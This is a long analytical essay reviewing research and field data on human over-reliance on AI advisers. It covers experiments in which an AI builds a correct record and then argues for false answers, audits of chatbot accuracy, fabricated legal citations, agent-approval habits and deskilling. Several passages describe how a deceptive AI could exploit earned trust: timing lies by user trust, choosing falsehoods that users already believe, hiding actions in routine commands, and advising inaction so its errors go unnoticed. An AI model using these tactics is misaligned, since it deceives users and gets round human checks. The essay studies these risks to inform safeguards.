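Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether an AI could correct for its users' trust. When a participant's trust rating rose above 8, the AI added a short *counter-explanation*, a reason its answer might be wrong. This cut over-reliance in those moments by 10 to 23%. When the rating fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which cut rejection of correct answers by 13 to 31%. Showing either kind of explanation constantly worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them carefully.

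The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Among people with high trust, over-reliance fell from 56% to 42%. The groups were small (30 people or fewer), and everyone learned the correct answer after every problem, which users of real systems usually don't.

Counter-explanations are vulnerable to deliberate deception because the system that gave the answer also supplies the reasons to doubt it, and a deceptive system could supply weak ones. Worse, the remedy requires the system to know how much each user trusts it, which a deceptive system could use to choose when to lie. Srinivasan and Thomason themselves warn against using such models of trust to manipulate people. A separate program could store the trust ratings and write the objections, which would remove both problems as long as it didn't share the first system's errors or aims.

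When trust was high, making participants wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide also reduced over-reliance. This measure is simpler and doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. When trust was low, the researchers showed a message that the AI was thinking, but it didn't help.

Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's might also reduce over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that measures that force people to think can reduce it. But judge-adviser experiments can't show how much answering first helps, because everyone in them does it. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group that sees the AI's answer straight away.

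The arithmetic gives some reason to expect a benefit from answering before seeing the oracle's answer. Assume that each question has two possible answers and that the reader, as in the worked example, is right 70% of the time unaided. After a hundred correct answers, the oracle's chance of error on an ordinary question is 1%. This falls to 0.4% if the reader's first answer agrees with the oracle's and rises to 2.3% if it differs. A $5 check against a $200 loss is worth making at 2.5%, so even disagreement falls just short of justifying one. On the decisive question, the oracle's chance of error is 15.1%, which falls to 7% after agreement and rises to 29% after disagreement. The reader can therefore use a first answer to decide where to focus checking.

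A reader who can only guess learns nothing from answering first, and such readers are often the ones who most need the oracle. It also takes work that many people consult an AI to avoid. The calculation assumes that the reader's mistakes and the oracle's false answers are unrelated. A deceiver who could guess what the reader already believed would choose a falsehood the reader was likely to reach unaided, and the reader would then take the agreement as confirmation.

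## Experiments in which a reliable AI adviser gives a false answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a preprint by Cameron Jones and four colleagues, is the most direct test so far of an adviser that gives a run of correct answers and then argues for a false one. They ran four experiments with just over a thousand people, using an AI instructed to persuade participants of an assigned answer, whether true or false.

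### Four answers and then a fifth

Everyone began by answering 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and participants also said how confident they were in their choice. The researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

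Each participant then discussed five of the questions with the adviser by text message. In the first four conversations, which built its record, the adviser argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the answer the participant had given. It succeeded if the participant ended up choosing its answer.

The researchers picked the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. Every adviser, whatever its record, agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Participants who never learned the right answers therefore couldn't tell a perfect adviser from a poor one by how often it agreed with them.

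The rules forbade participants to look anything up, and the researchers excluded the few who admitted doing so, so any effect of the AI's record on the fifth answer can't be explained by people checking less.

### With feedback and without it

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about (average confidence 21 out of 100). The adviser persuaded 95% of people after giving only correct answers, 80% after a mixed record and 61% after giving only wrong answers. If people that unsure had changed their answers at random, the rate would have been about 40%.

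Half of these fifth answers were true, so the figures cover both good and bad advice. When the adviser argued for a false answer, it persuaded 23 of 24 people (96%) after a perfect record and 15 of 21 (71%) after a mixed one. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in 25. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students, who were not told the right answers. Students followed the adviser 90% of the time after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after four false answers in a row.

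Yet these students had not accepted every false answer. When students disagreed with the adviser during the first four conversations, they gave in 53% of the time if it was always wrong and 83% of the time if it was always right. In a survey afterwards, they also estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes. But these students' doubts about particular claims did not turn into doubts about the adviser, and by the fifth question they followed it as readily as everyone else.

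The design made it harder than usual to judge the adviser without feedback. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, because the researchers had looked for questions on which intuition fails. In ordinary life, confident beliefs are more often right, so an adviser that kept contradicting them would look suspect. Jones and colleagues note that in two earlier studies of human advice, people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Their own result is best read as showing that this ability can fail completely.

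### Talking people out of a right answer

Students who are only guessing have little reason to defend their answer, so for the fifth question, the third experiment used the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the false answer. Some of the 420 students received feedback and others did not. Half had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "an experimental AI assistant" that named an answer as correct and gave no reasons.

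The table gives the share who gave up their right answer.

| | After a perfect record | After a wholly wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

People this confident would have switched at random less than 3% of the time. The differences between the two records were small enough to be chance without feedback, but large with it. The adviser most often misled the group whose feedback had shown its record to be perfect.

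Those people had learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, that all four of the adviser's were right, and that the adviser had been right both times they disagreed with it. Following the adviser again was reasonable on that evidence alone. The third who refused presumably had a reason for their answer that the adviser could not undermine.

The results for bare hints, which gave an answer without any argument, are relevant to the proposal to restrict an oracle to "yes" or "no". After a perfect record, a false bare hint persuaded 25% of people, compared with 67% for a false answer given in conversation. The restriction therefore helped a good deal, but the adviser's record still mattered. When people got feedback, a perfect record raised the odds of adopting a false hint about fivefold compared with a wholly wrong record. The increase in conversation was about eightfold,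 and the planned test found no reliable difference between the two effects. A simple explanation for both results is that people learn from feedback how much an adviser's answer is worth, and a good argument adds to that separately.

Among students who received no feedback, an adviser that gave bare answers won 81% of the disagreements in the first four conversations when it was right, but also 48% when it was wrong. An adviser that gave hints won 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so students showed no ability to tell true hints from false ones. An argument can persuade readers, but it also lets them look for faults in the reasoning.

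The 67% may understate what a determined deceiver could achieve, because the AI in the first three experiments sometimes gave up. Across the first four experiments, it abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but only once in the 1,467 in which it had to defend a true one. Nearly half of the cases in which it gave up concerned a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles every day. The fourth experiment replaced GPT-4.5 with the newer GPT-5, which never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the hardest positions by then, but that accounts for only part of the change.

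### People in the adviser's place

In the fourth experiment, 386 American adults took part online. Some played the adviser, while others received advice from one of them or from GPT-5. Nobody was told which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser's record was either perfect or mixed. The fifth question was again one that people felt confident about, and the adviser's answer to it was true half the time.

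The AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper does not separately report how often people accepted false answers after the AI had a perfect record, but its totals imply a minimum. About half of the fifth answers were false, so even if everyone who rejected the AI's answer had been rejecting a false one, roughly 80% of the people to whom it argued for a false answer would still have accepted it.

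Jones and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between human and AI advisers. People may expect a machine to behave consistently, and so rely more on its past answers to predict its next one. Or the human advisers may have undermined their good records by the way they argued. They had to defend answers assigned at random, disagreed with those answers nearly half the time, and often could not explain a right answer convincingly. The survey fits the second explanation. Participants thought that human and AI advisers with perfect records had been wrong about equally often, but a perfect record led them to rate only the AI as more reliable.

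People can also earn belief through a record of correct answers, as the human liars in Ettinger and Jehiel's game clearly did, with twenty reports instead of five. This experiment doesn't show otherwise, because a human expert would be able to explain a right answer. The fourth experiment shows that a record works at least as well for a machine, which the earlier game left open.

### Whether the record adds trust or only keeps it

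The fourth experiment also compared a good record with no record at all. The AI prevailed in 83% of disagreements in its first conversation and in 90% after it had given four right answers. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). For human advisers, the figures were 50% and 51%. The paper concludes that trust in AI systems like this one starts high and is lost rather than gained.

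If that is right, a good record does not make an AI's false answer harder to resist than it would have been when people first used the AI. It only means that the AI has not lost trust through errors. The warning would then apply to any fluent AI, including one that nobody has used before.

The planned test was weak, however. About 80% of the answers in the first conversations were true, against half of those in the last, and true answers generally persuade more people. The test therefore compared an adviser with no record and mostly true answers with one that had a perfect record and many false answers. The researchers noticed this and ran another comparison, using as the baseline the first conversations of the group with the mixed record, where the adviser's answer was as likely to be false as true. The share of conversations in which the AI prevailed then rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04).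 But they chose this comparison after seeing the data, it mixes true and false answers, and the evidence weakened (p = 0.10) when they used all the first conversations as the baseline and adjusted for whether the answer was true. There was also little room for improvement, since an adviser that already prevails 83% of the time can gain at most 17 points.

The third experiment is a better test, because its last answers were all false and its last questions were all chosen in the same way. Among students who received no feedback, and so could not be sure of the adviser's record, about 43% gave up their right answer after a conversation. Among those with feedback, the share was 67% if the record was perfect and 21% if it was wholly wrong. A known good record seems to have raised the share about as much as a known bad one lowered it. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap as large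 as the one between 67% and 43% less than one time in a hundred.

The researchers did not plan this comparison either. Feedback showed people the adviser's record, but also that two of their own confident answers were wrong, which might make anyone more willing to yield. However, the students whose adviser was always wrong learned the same thing about themselves and yielded less.

The first two experiments look different because people had no firm opinion on the last question. They accepted the adviser's answer about 89% of the time when they didn't know its record, and only slightly more often, 95% of the time, when they knew its record was perfect. When they knew its record was bad, the rate fell to 61%. So the paper's conclusion seems to hold when people have no settled view, but not when they are confident of the right answer. The decisive question is more likely to be one on which people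 have no settled view. A deceiver who could choose such a question would need to avoid a bad record more than to build a good one.

It is also unclear whether people's high initial willingness to accept the AI's answers should be called trust. In the third experiment's first round of disagreements, students with feedback gave in to a conversation 61% to 74% of the time but to a bare hint only about 30% of the time. If people had arrived believing whatever an AI says, the hints should have persuaded more of them. Much of the adviser's early success must have come from its arguments. Some of it may come from credibility that chatbots earned before the experiment, since many of these people will have used them and found them mostly right. The weaker effect of the hints doesn't rule this out, because a hint labelled "experimental AI assistant" would benefit little from that reputation.

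### What feedback can teach

People who learn the right answers come to distrust an adviser that is often wrong, while those who don't may go on following it indefinitely. This is the reason for wanting users to find out how an AI's answers turned out. But when an adviser answers correctly until the last question, feedback confirms its record and makes its false answer more persuasive. In the third experiment, false answers succeeded 67% of the time after a confirmed perfect record and 38% after an unconfirmed one.

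Feedback also did not tell people why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment's survey, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Those whose adviser was always wrong rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The adviser could have answered correctly but was following instructions to argue for the wrong answers. If people were undecided between error and deliberate deception after feedback exposed four false answers in a row, they would probably take a single false answer after a long good record to be a mistake.

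People sometimes followed the adviser even after settling on a low opinion of it. The same group rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its next answer. The researchers relate this to the distinction between trust and reliance.

Knowledge of the subject helped only when people were confident. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue, and estimated that people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to give in to a true answer than to a false one. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. Participants who said they were experienced in physics, logic or probability gave more right answers at the start, but the adviser persuaded them just as often. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better.

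### How far the results carry

Four correct answers are a very short record, though they still give meaningful evidence of competence. In the worked example, they would cut the probability that a source is mediocre from 30% to about 10%. But they can't reproduce months of daily use, in which people stop reading closely or forget that they ever had doubts. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and those in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. A long record could have a larger effect, or about the same one if a few early successes already produce the full effect.

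The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used older adults and again found that an adviser with a perfect record had more influence than one with a mixed record, which suggests that this result isn't limited to students. But the striking result that a very inaccurate adviser loses no influence when people get no feedback comes only from the students.

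Participants had no money at stake and probably cared little whether a helium balloon moves forwards or backwards in an accelerating car. Someone deciding on surgery might argue longer or ask for another opinion. But many people consult an AI because they don't know the answer, as was the case in the first two experiments. People also had good reason to defer to the AI on the puzzles, since their own intuitions had been wrong. The success rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to everyday use. The differences between groups that faced the same kinds of question are more informative.

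The work is a preprint, and some of its groups are small. In its favour, the researchers registered their hypotheses before analysing the data, reported the ones that failed, and released the transcripts. They had expected people to detect a bad adviser even without feedback.

### Misleading AI without an earned record

Other experiments have tested how often people accept false answers from an AI that had no record of correct answers. They help show how much of this acceptance occurs without such a record.

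Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate how true statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, then reconsider after seeing an AI's verdict. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, a much older model than today's. A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false news headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. A deceptive explanation added a further 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did.

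People who said they trusted the AI more were more easily misled by its answers when it gave no explanation. The extra effect of the explanations was no larger for them than for others. Danry and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire at the end and did not vary the AI's accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a record of correct answers. But like the hint results, they show that a false answer with an argument attached can do harm among people who don't especially trust the source.

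Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner, either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, argued for the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and a wrong answer on the others. Participants knew that the help "may or may not be helpful". When the partner argued for a false answer, 46% of those paired with the AI chose it, against 35% of those paired with a person. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so the AI raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points.

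That is far below the 96% in the first Jones experiment, and the two studies differ in ways that should matter. The quiz-takers had money at stake, faced easier questions, and had an adviser with no good record. The quiz figure also counts everyone who answered, including those who already preferred the false answer, whereas Jones and colleagues counted only people who had first chosen the opposite answer.

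As the quiz went on, the rate at which participants adopted the AI's false answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while the rate for its true answers did not reliably fall. After a participant firmly rejected one of its falsehoods, the rate at which they followed the AI dropped from 73% to 61%. Participants paired with a person showed no such change. Both studies found that people respond more to an AI's past conduct than to a person's. In the quiz, this reduced the AI's influence because half of what it argued was false.

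Only one of these comparison studies has anything like a varying record of correct answers. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) reports an experiment run at two public events in Poland. Players of a quiz game chose among four answers and could see hints from a language model. They knew that some hints might mislead them, but not how many. Players followed 459 of the 1,373 false hints displayed, or 33%. When a false hint appeared after a player had already picked the right answer, the player switched to the wrong one about 17% of the time.

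The larger the share of truthful hints a player had seen so far, the more often they followed the next hint and the less often they rejected a false one. Age, sex and education made no detectable difference. Taken at face value, the effect of truthful hints is the one that writers on AI oracles fear, and it appeared outside the laboratory, in several hundred games played by volunteers.

The design of the game weakens the case that the AI's record influenced players. Players who answered without asking for a hint sometimes received one anyway. It always pointed to an answer other than the one they had picked, so if they had picked the right answer, the hint was false. Players who knew more would therefore have received more false hints, and they would also have been better at rejecting them, even if the AI's record had no effect on them. Wilczyński and colleagues used a statistical model that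 allows for differences between players, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

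## What deployed AI systems show about checking

Jones and colleagues fixed their adviser's record in advance, and participants saw all of it within minutes. People who use a chatbot at home or at work form an opinion of it over months, from a record that is mostly good but uneven.

### An uneven record

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a recent independent audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the answers a regular user would have got from leading chatbots in the summer of 2026. Full Fact asked the chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. The errors were often outdated facts, or rules from one UK nation presented as if they applied across the UK.

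TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, gives examples. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and to 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were right or out of date. People in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game could use the AI's stated confidence to sort its good answers from its bad ones, but these chatbots' users had no such clue.

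Someone who asks a question once won't see that the answer changes from day to day. Asking again later takes little effort and would catch some of these errors. It would miss errors that the chatbot repeats every time, and a source that meant to mislead could easily be consistent.

Chatbots have more trouble with falsehoods that somebody is actively spreading. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, which was better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. When a chatbot repeats a false story as true, the government behind the story benefits from credibility the chatbot earned on other subjects, without having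 to build a record of its own. This can happen even if neither the chatbot nor its maker intends to deceive anyone.

In a separate test that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several chatbots about claims its reporters were about to publish articles on, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models, for example, described an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. These were hard cases, often from breaking news, so the test is weak evidence about the error rate on everyday questions.

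The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran a larger test in 2025, in which journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*). DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 20% contained major factual errors. The 45% figure overstates how often the facts were wrong, because a significant issue could also be a poor source or missing context. The assistants were also improving. The EBU found that the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's results had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

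A person who judges a chatbot by one overall error rate can be misled when its accuracy varies by subject. Suppose someone asks a hundred questions. The chatbot has a 99% chance of being right on 95 of them and a 75% chance on the other five, which concern recently changed rules. It will make about 2.2 errors, so even a person who discovers all of them will put its error rate at 2.2%. If a check costs $5 and a wrong answer would lose $200, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 2.5%. The person will therefore stop checking, even on the five questions where the chance of error is ten times that threshold. Keeping a separate estimate for each subject would avoid this, but five questions are very few to learn from, since the chatbot would get all five right about one time in four.

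### Counting the incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used it to count cases of over-reliance from 2015 to 2025. They gave three language models identical instructions and the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents, and counted only the 147 (11%) that all three labelled as over-reliance. The yearly number rose as the database grew, and over-reliance made up a sustained share of the total.

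One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them on 78. The published rates imply that the researcher rejected about 11 of the 37 incidents the models had counted and added about 11 of the 63 they had not. If the whole database follows the same pattern, the models wrongly included about 40 incidents and missed about 200, so the real number may be nearer 300 than 147, though this is a rough estimate. According to the paper, half of the sample came from incidents the models had counted, but its table gives 37%.

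The count shows that people often act on AI output without checking it, but it can't show that a good record was the reason. The instructions to the models defined over-reliance as trusting a system too much without adequate verification. Short incident descriptions rarely reveal whether the person had used the system for years or for the first time. The instructions also excluded malicious use and cases where an AI had deceived someone, so the count may have left out deliberate lies from a trusted oracle.

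Incident databases depend heavily on news coverage, so they miss whatever nobody reports, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that the method favours sudden, visible harms. Subtle persuasion rarely produces a reportable event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests treating incident counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

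Over-reliance is also hard to measure with the database, because errors enter it only after somebody notices them. If people checked less, more errors would do harm but a smaller share of them would be noticed, so the count could rise or fall.

### Invented court cases

Lawyers who use AI to draft legal documents sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of rulings that deal with such citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025, with about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 American rulings, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The threefold rise may reflect wider use of AI and more alert judges as well as careless lawyers.

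These cases are useful because the missing check was easy. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database. In May 2026 a federal court in California fined a lawyer $1,000 over a single fabricated case and ordered the lawyer to send the ruling to the client and the bar. If looking up a citation costs $5 of a lawyer's time and the court is sure to notice a fake, a $1,000 fine makes the check worthwhile when the chance of a fake exceeds 0.5%. In the worked example, the expected error rate after a hundred correct answers was still 1%, which is above that threshold.

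The actual error rate is probably much higher. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. So the lawyers in Charlotin's database were not careful readers misled by good evidence. Some may have seen the tool do well on earlier questions and stopped checking. Others may have been short of time, or may never have learned that these systems invent cases. A list of rulings doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

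Nobody knows how many invented citations courts have missed, but the share is probably smaller than in most other fields, because opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes and a judge reads the filings. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension or a rash has no opponent or judge to check the answer.

### What users say and what they approve

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links in its answers, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. The article appeared in *Press Gazette*, a trade publication for journalists, who benefit from those clicks. The figure is only a loose measure of checking, since people click links for other reasons and can check an answer without them.

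A citation may even discourage checking. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports on a survey suggesting that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, a chatbot borrows some of its credibility, as did the caller who claimed to work for Roy's bank, and a reader who recognises a newspaper's name may see no need to open the article. But the article may be fake. In Full Fact's five-month test, a Gemini model produced a false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles as evidence.

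Developers can see what users do as well as what they say. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, asked for permission by default before it ran a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to let it run without any manual approval. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

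Anthropic describes the rise as a gradual accumulation of trust, but adds that the product asked for approval by default, so some people may have needed time to change the settings. Selection could also produce a rise. If 20 out of 100 new users approve everything automatically and all of them stay, while half of the other 80 get tired of the prompts and leave, the share goes from 20% to 33% without anyone changing their habits.

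Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented for approval. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

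Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default on several subscription plans. It reads the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be right, but a careful person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative. The same users look harder at a plan, where an objection can change hours of work, than at a single routine command, which roughly matches the checking threshold. A source trying to mislead them would therefore do better to hide something in a routine command than in a plan.

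Effort explains some of this behaviour at least as well as trust does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the users had approved all actions in advance. They knew this was risky, but the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the request gave users too little information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Someone who can't judge a request by reading it has little reason to read it, whatever the assistant's record.

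### Reviewers of AI-written code

The best field evidence on whether checking declines comes from software projects on GitHub, where AI agents propose changes to the code and people review them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and 52% of reviewers became more approving while 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest.

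In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' changes and 38% of those written by people in the same projects. The figure for people had dropped to 29% by June, and the figure for agents had reached 42% by July, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, so smaller, easier changes don't explain the rise.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a reasonable response to good code, because comments fell as approvals rose. That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mainly to point out problems. Better code would draw fewer comments and more approvals even from someone who read every line. All four main agents received updates that year, but the researchers had no measure of code quality. They acknowledge that if it improved, the rise in approvals would be rational.

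The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This could mean reviewers had too much work, which would give them a reason to skim regardless of what they thought of the agents.

None of these logs includes the kind of comparison Dell'Acqua made with his recruiters, between users of an accurate system and similar users of a less accurate one. A developer could make that comparison by giving randomly chosen users an older model for some months and then planting the same harmless error in everyone's output. If users of the better model missed the error more often, that model's record would be the likely cause. Without random assignment, people who have used a system hundreds of times will differ from newcomers in skill, workload and how much they like the product.

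### Doctors after routine use

Hospitals can measure vigilance more directly, because they record what doctors find with and without a machine's help. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, these tools raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

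Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed without an AI tool after it had been introduced. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without it. The 6-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true drop could be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

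The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. The mix of patients did change, but adjusting for their age and sex did not remove the effect. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

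A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using an AI tool, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the tool | While using it | After giving it up |
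|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the tool was statistically reliable. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after giving up the tool could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. That range excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but not a smaller one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that doctors trained with AI did better later, but their study included only six people.

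The Polish doctors worked with the tool on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians gave it up altogether, and this difference may matter. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less actively on a day without the tool, but may return to searching actively after enough of those days. Neither study tested this explanation.

If the Polish result is right, the 8.1-point benefit may be overstated. Doctors in those trials who examined some patients with the tool and others without it may have become worse at unaided examinations, which would make the tool look better by comparison.

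The studies are only indirect evidence about false answers, because they measured how well doctors found growths without the machine. But a doctor who has become worse at searching, whether from trusting the tool or from lack of practice, is also more likely to miss a growth that the machine misses.

### When people find out

A doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out, or may find out only years later if the patient develops cancer. None of the usage data shows how often ordinary users learn whether an answer was right, but the subjects Full Fact chose give some idea of which answers they will later learn were right or wrong.

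A voter who wrongly believes that no identification is needed will find out at the polling station, but someone who repeats a wrong figure for the number of migrants who arrived in small boats will probably never learn of the mistake. Gemini gave such a figure on 4 August 2026, after subtracting July's arrivals from the running total and overlooking that the total included 1 August. The calculation looked sensible, and almost nobody would have had a reason to redo it.

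If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they qualify for a benefit or other entitlement, they will apply and an official will correct them, but if it wrongly tells them that they don't qualify, they won't apply and nobody will correct them. In general, false answers that lead people to do nothing are harder to discover than those that lead them to act. A deceiver could exploit this by advising against an investigation, a second opinion or a claim.

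A system therefore looks more accurate than it is when users discover only some of its errors. If a chatbot is wrong on ten answers in a hundred and its user discovers two, the user has good reason to think it is 98% accurate. If a missed error would lose them $200, a user following the checking rule would then stop making checks that are worth four times their cost.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people now ask language models about life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Users can judge such advice only by whether it seemed sensible or pleasant, and the models tend to agree with their users.

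Public audits can supply some of the feedback that individuals lack, but only on the questions auditors ask. Full Fact's daily questions would have caught the outdated name of the prime minister no matter how few users noticed it. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

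## Human deceivers who earned belief with true reports

The caller who robbed Roy had no record of his own, so he relied on the bank's. But some human deceivers earned part of their credibility by telling the truth, as an AI does when it answers well, and others found ways to make a record that looked flawless to the person they meant to rob.

### The spy who warned of the invasion

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, approached the British three times in 1941 without success. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he then posed as a pro-Nazi Spanish official bound for London, and German intelligence recruited him. He went to Lisbon instead and made up reports using a guidebook to England, reference books and magazines. He had never seen Britain, and told his controller that men in Glasgow would "do anything for a litre of wine", but the Germans noticed nothing wrong. According to the National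 Archives, nearly all of Britain's other double agents had begun as genuine German spies. Pujol's reports were invented from the start, and nobody checked them.

In 1942 he came to London, where MI5 gave him the code name Garbo and a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris. Together they invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. MI5 first wanted the Germans to trust its agents enough for the Allies to use them in military deception.

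Some of that confidence rested on invented reports. Harris and Pujol described one sub-agent's perilous secret trip to the Isle of Wight, which raised the Germans' opinion of him. They also invented a network of caves in southern England, according to the National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*. When a sub-agent should have seen something that the Allies wanted to hide, they supplied an excuse. For example, they said that an imaginary man in Liverpool had fallen ill just before a fleet sailed from there. They later reported that he had died, and the local newspaper ran an obituary.

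Other reports were true but useless. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, a sub-agent on the Clyde reported that a convoy had left port painted in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late to warn anyone. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent."

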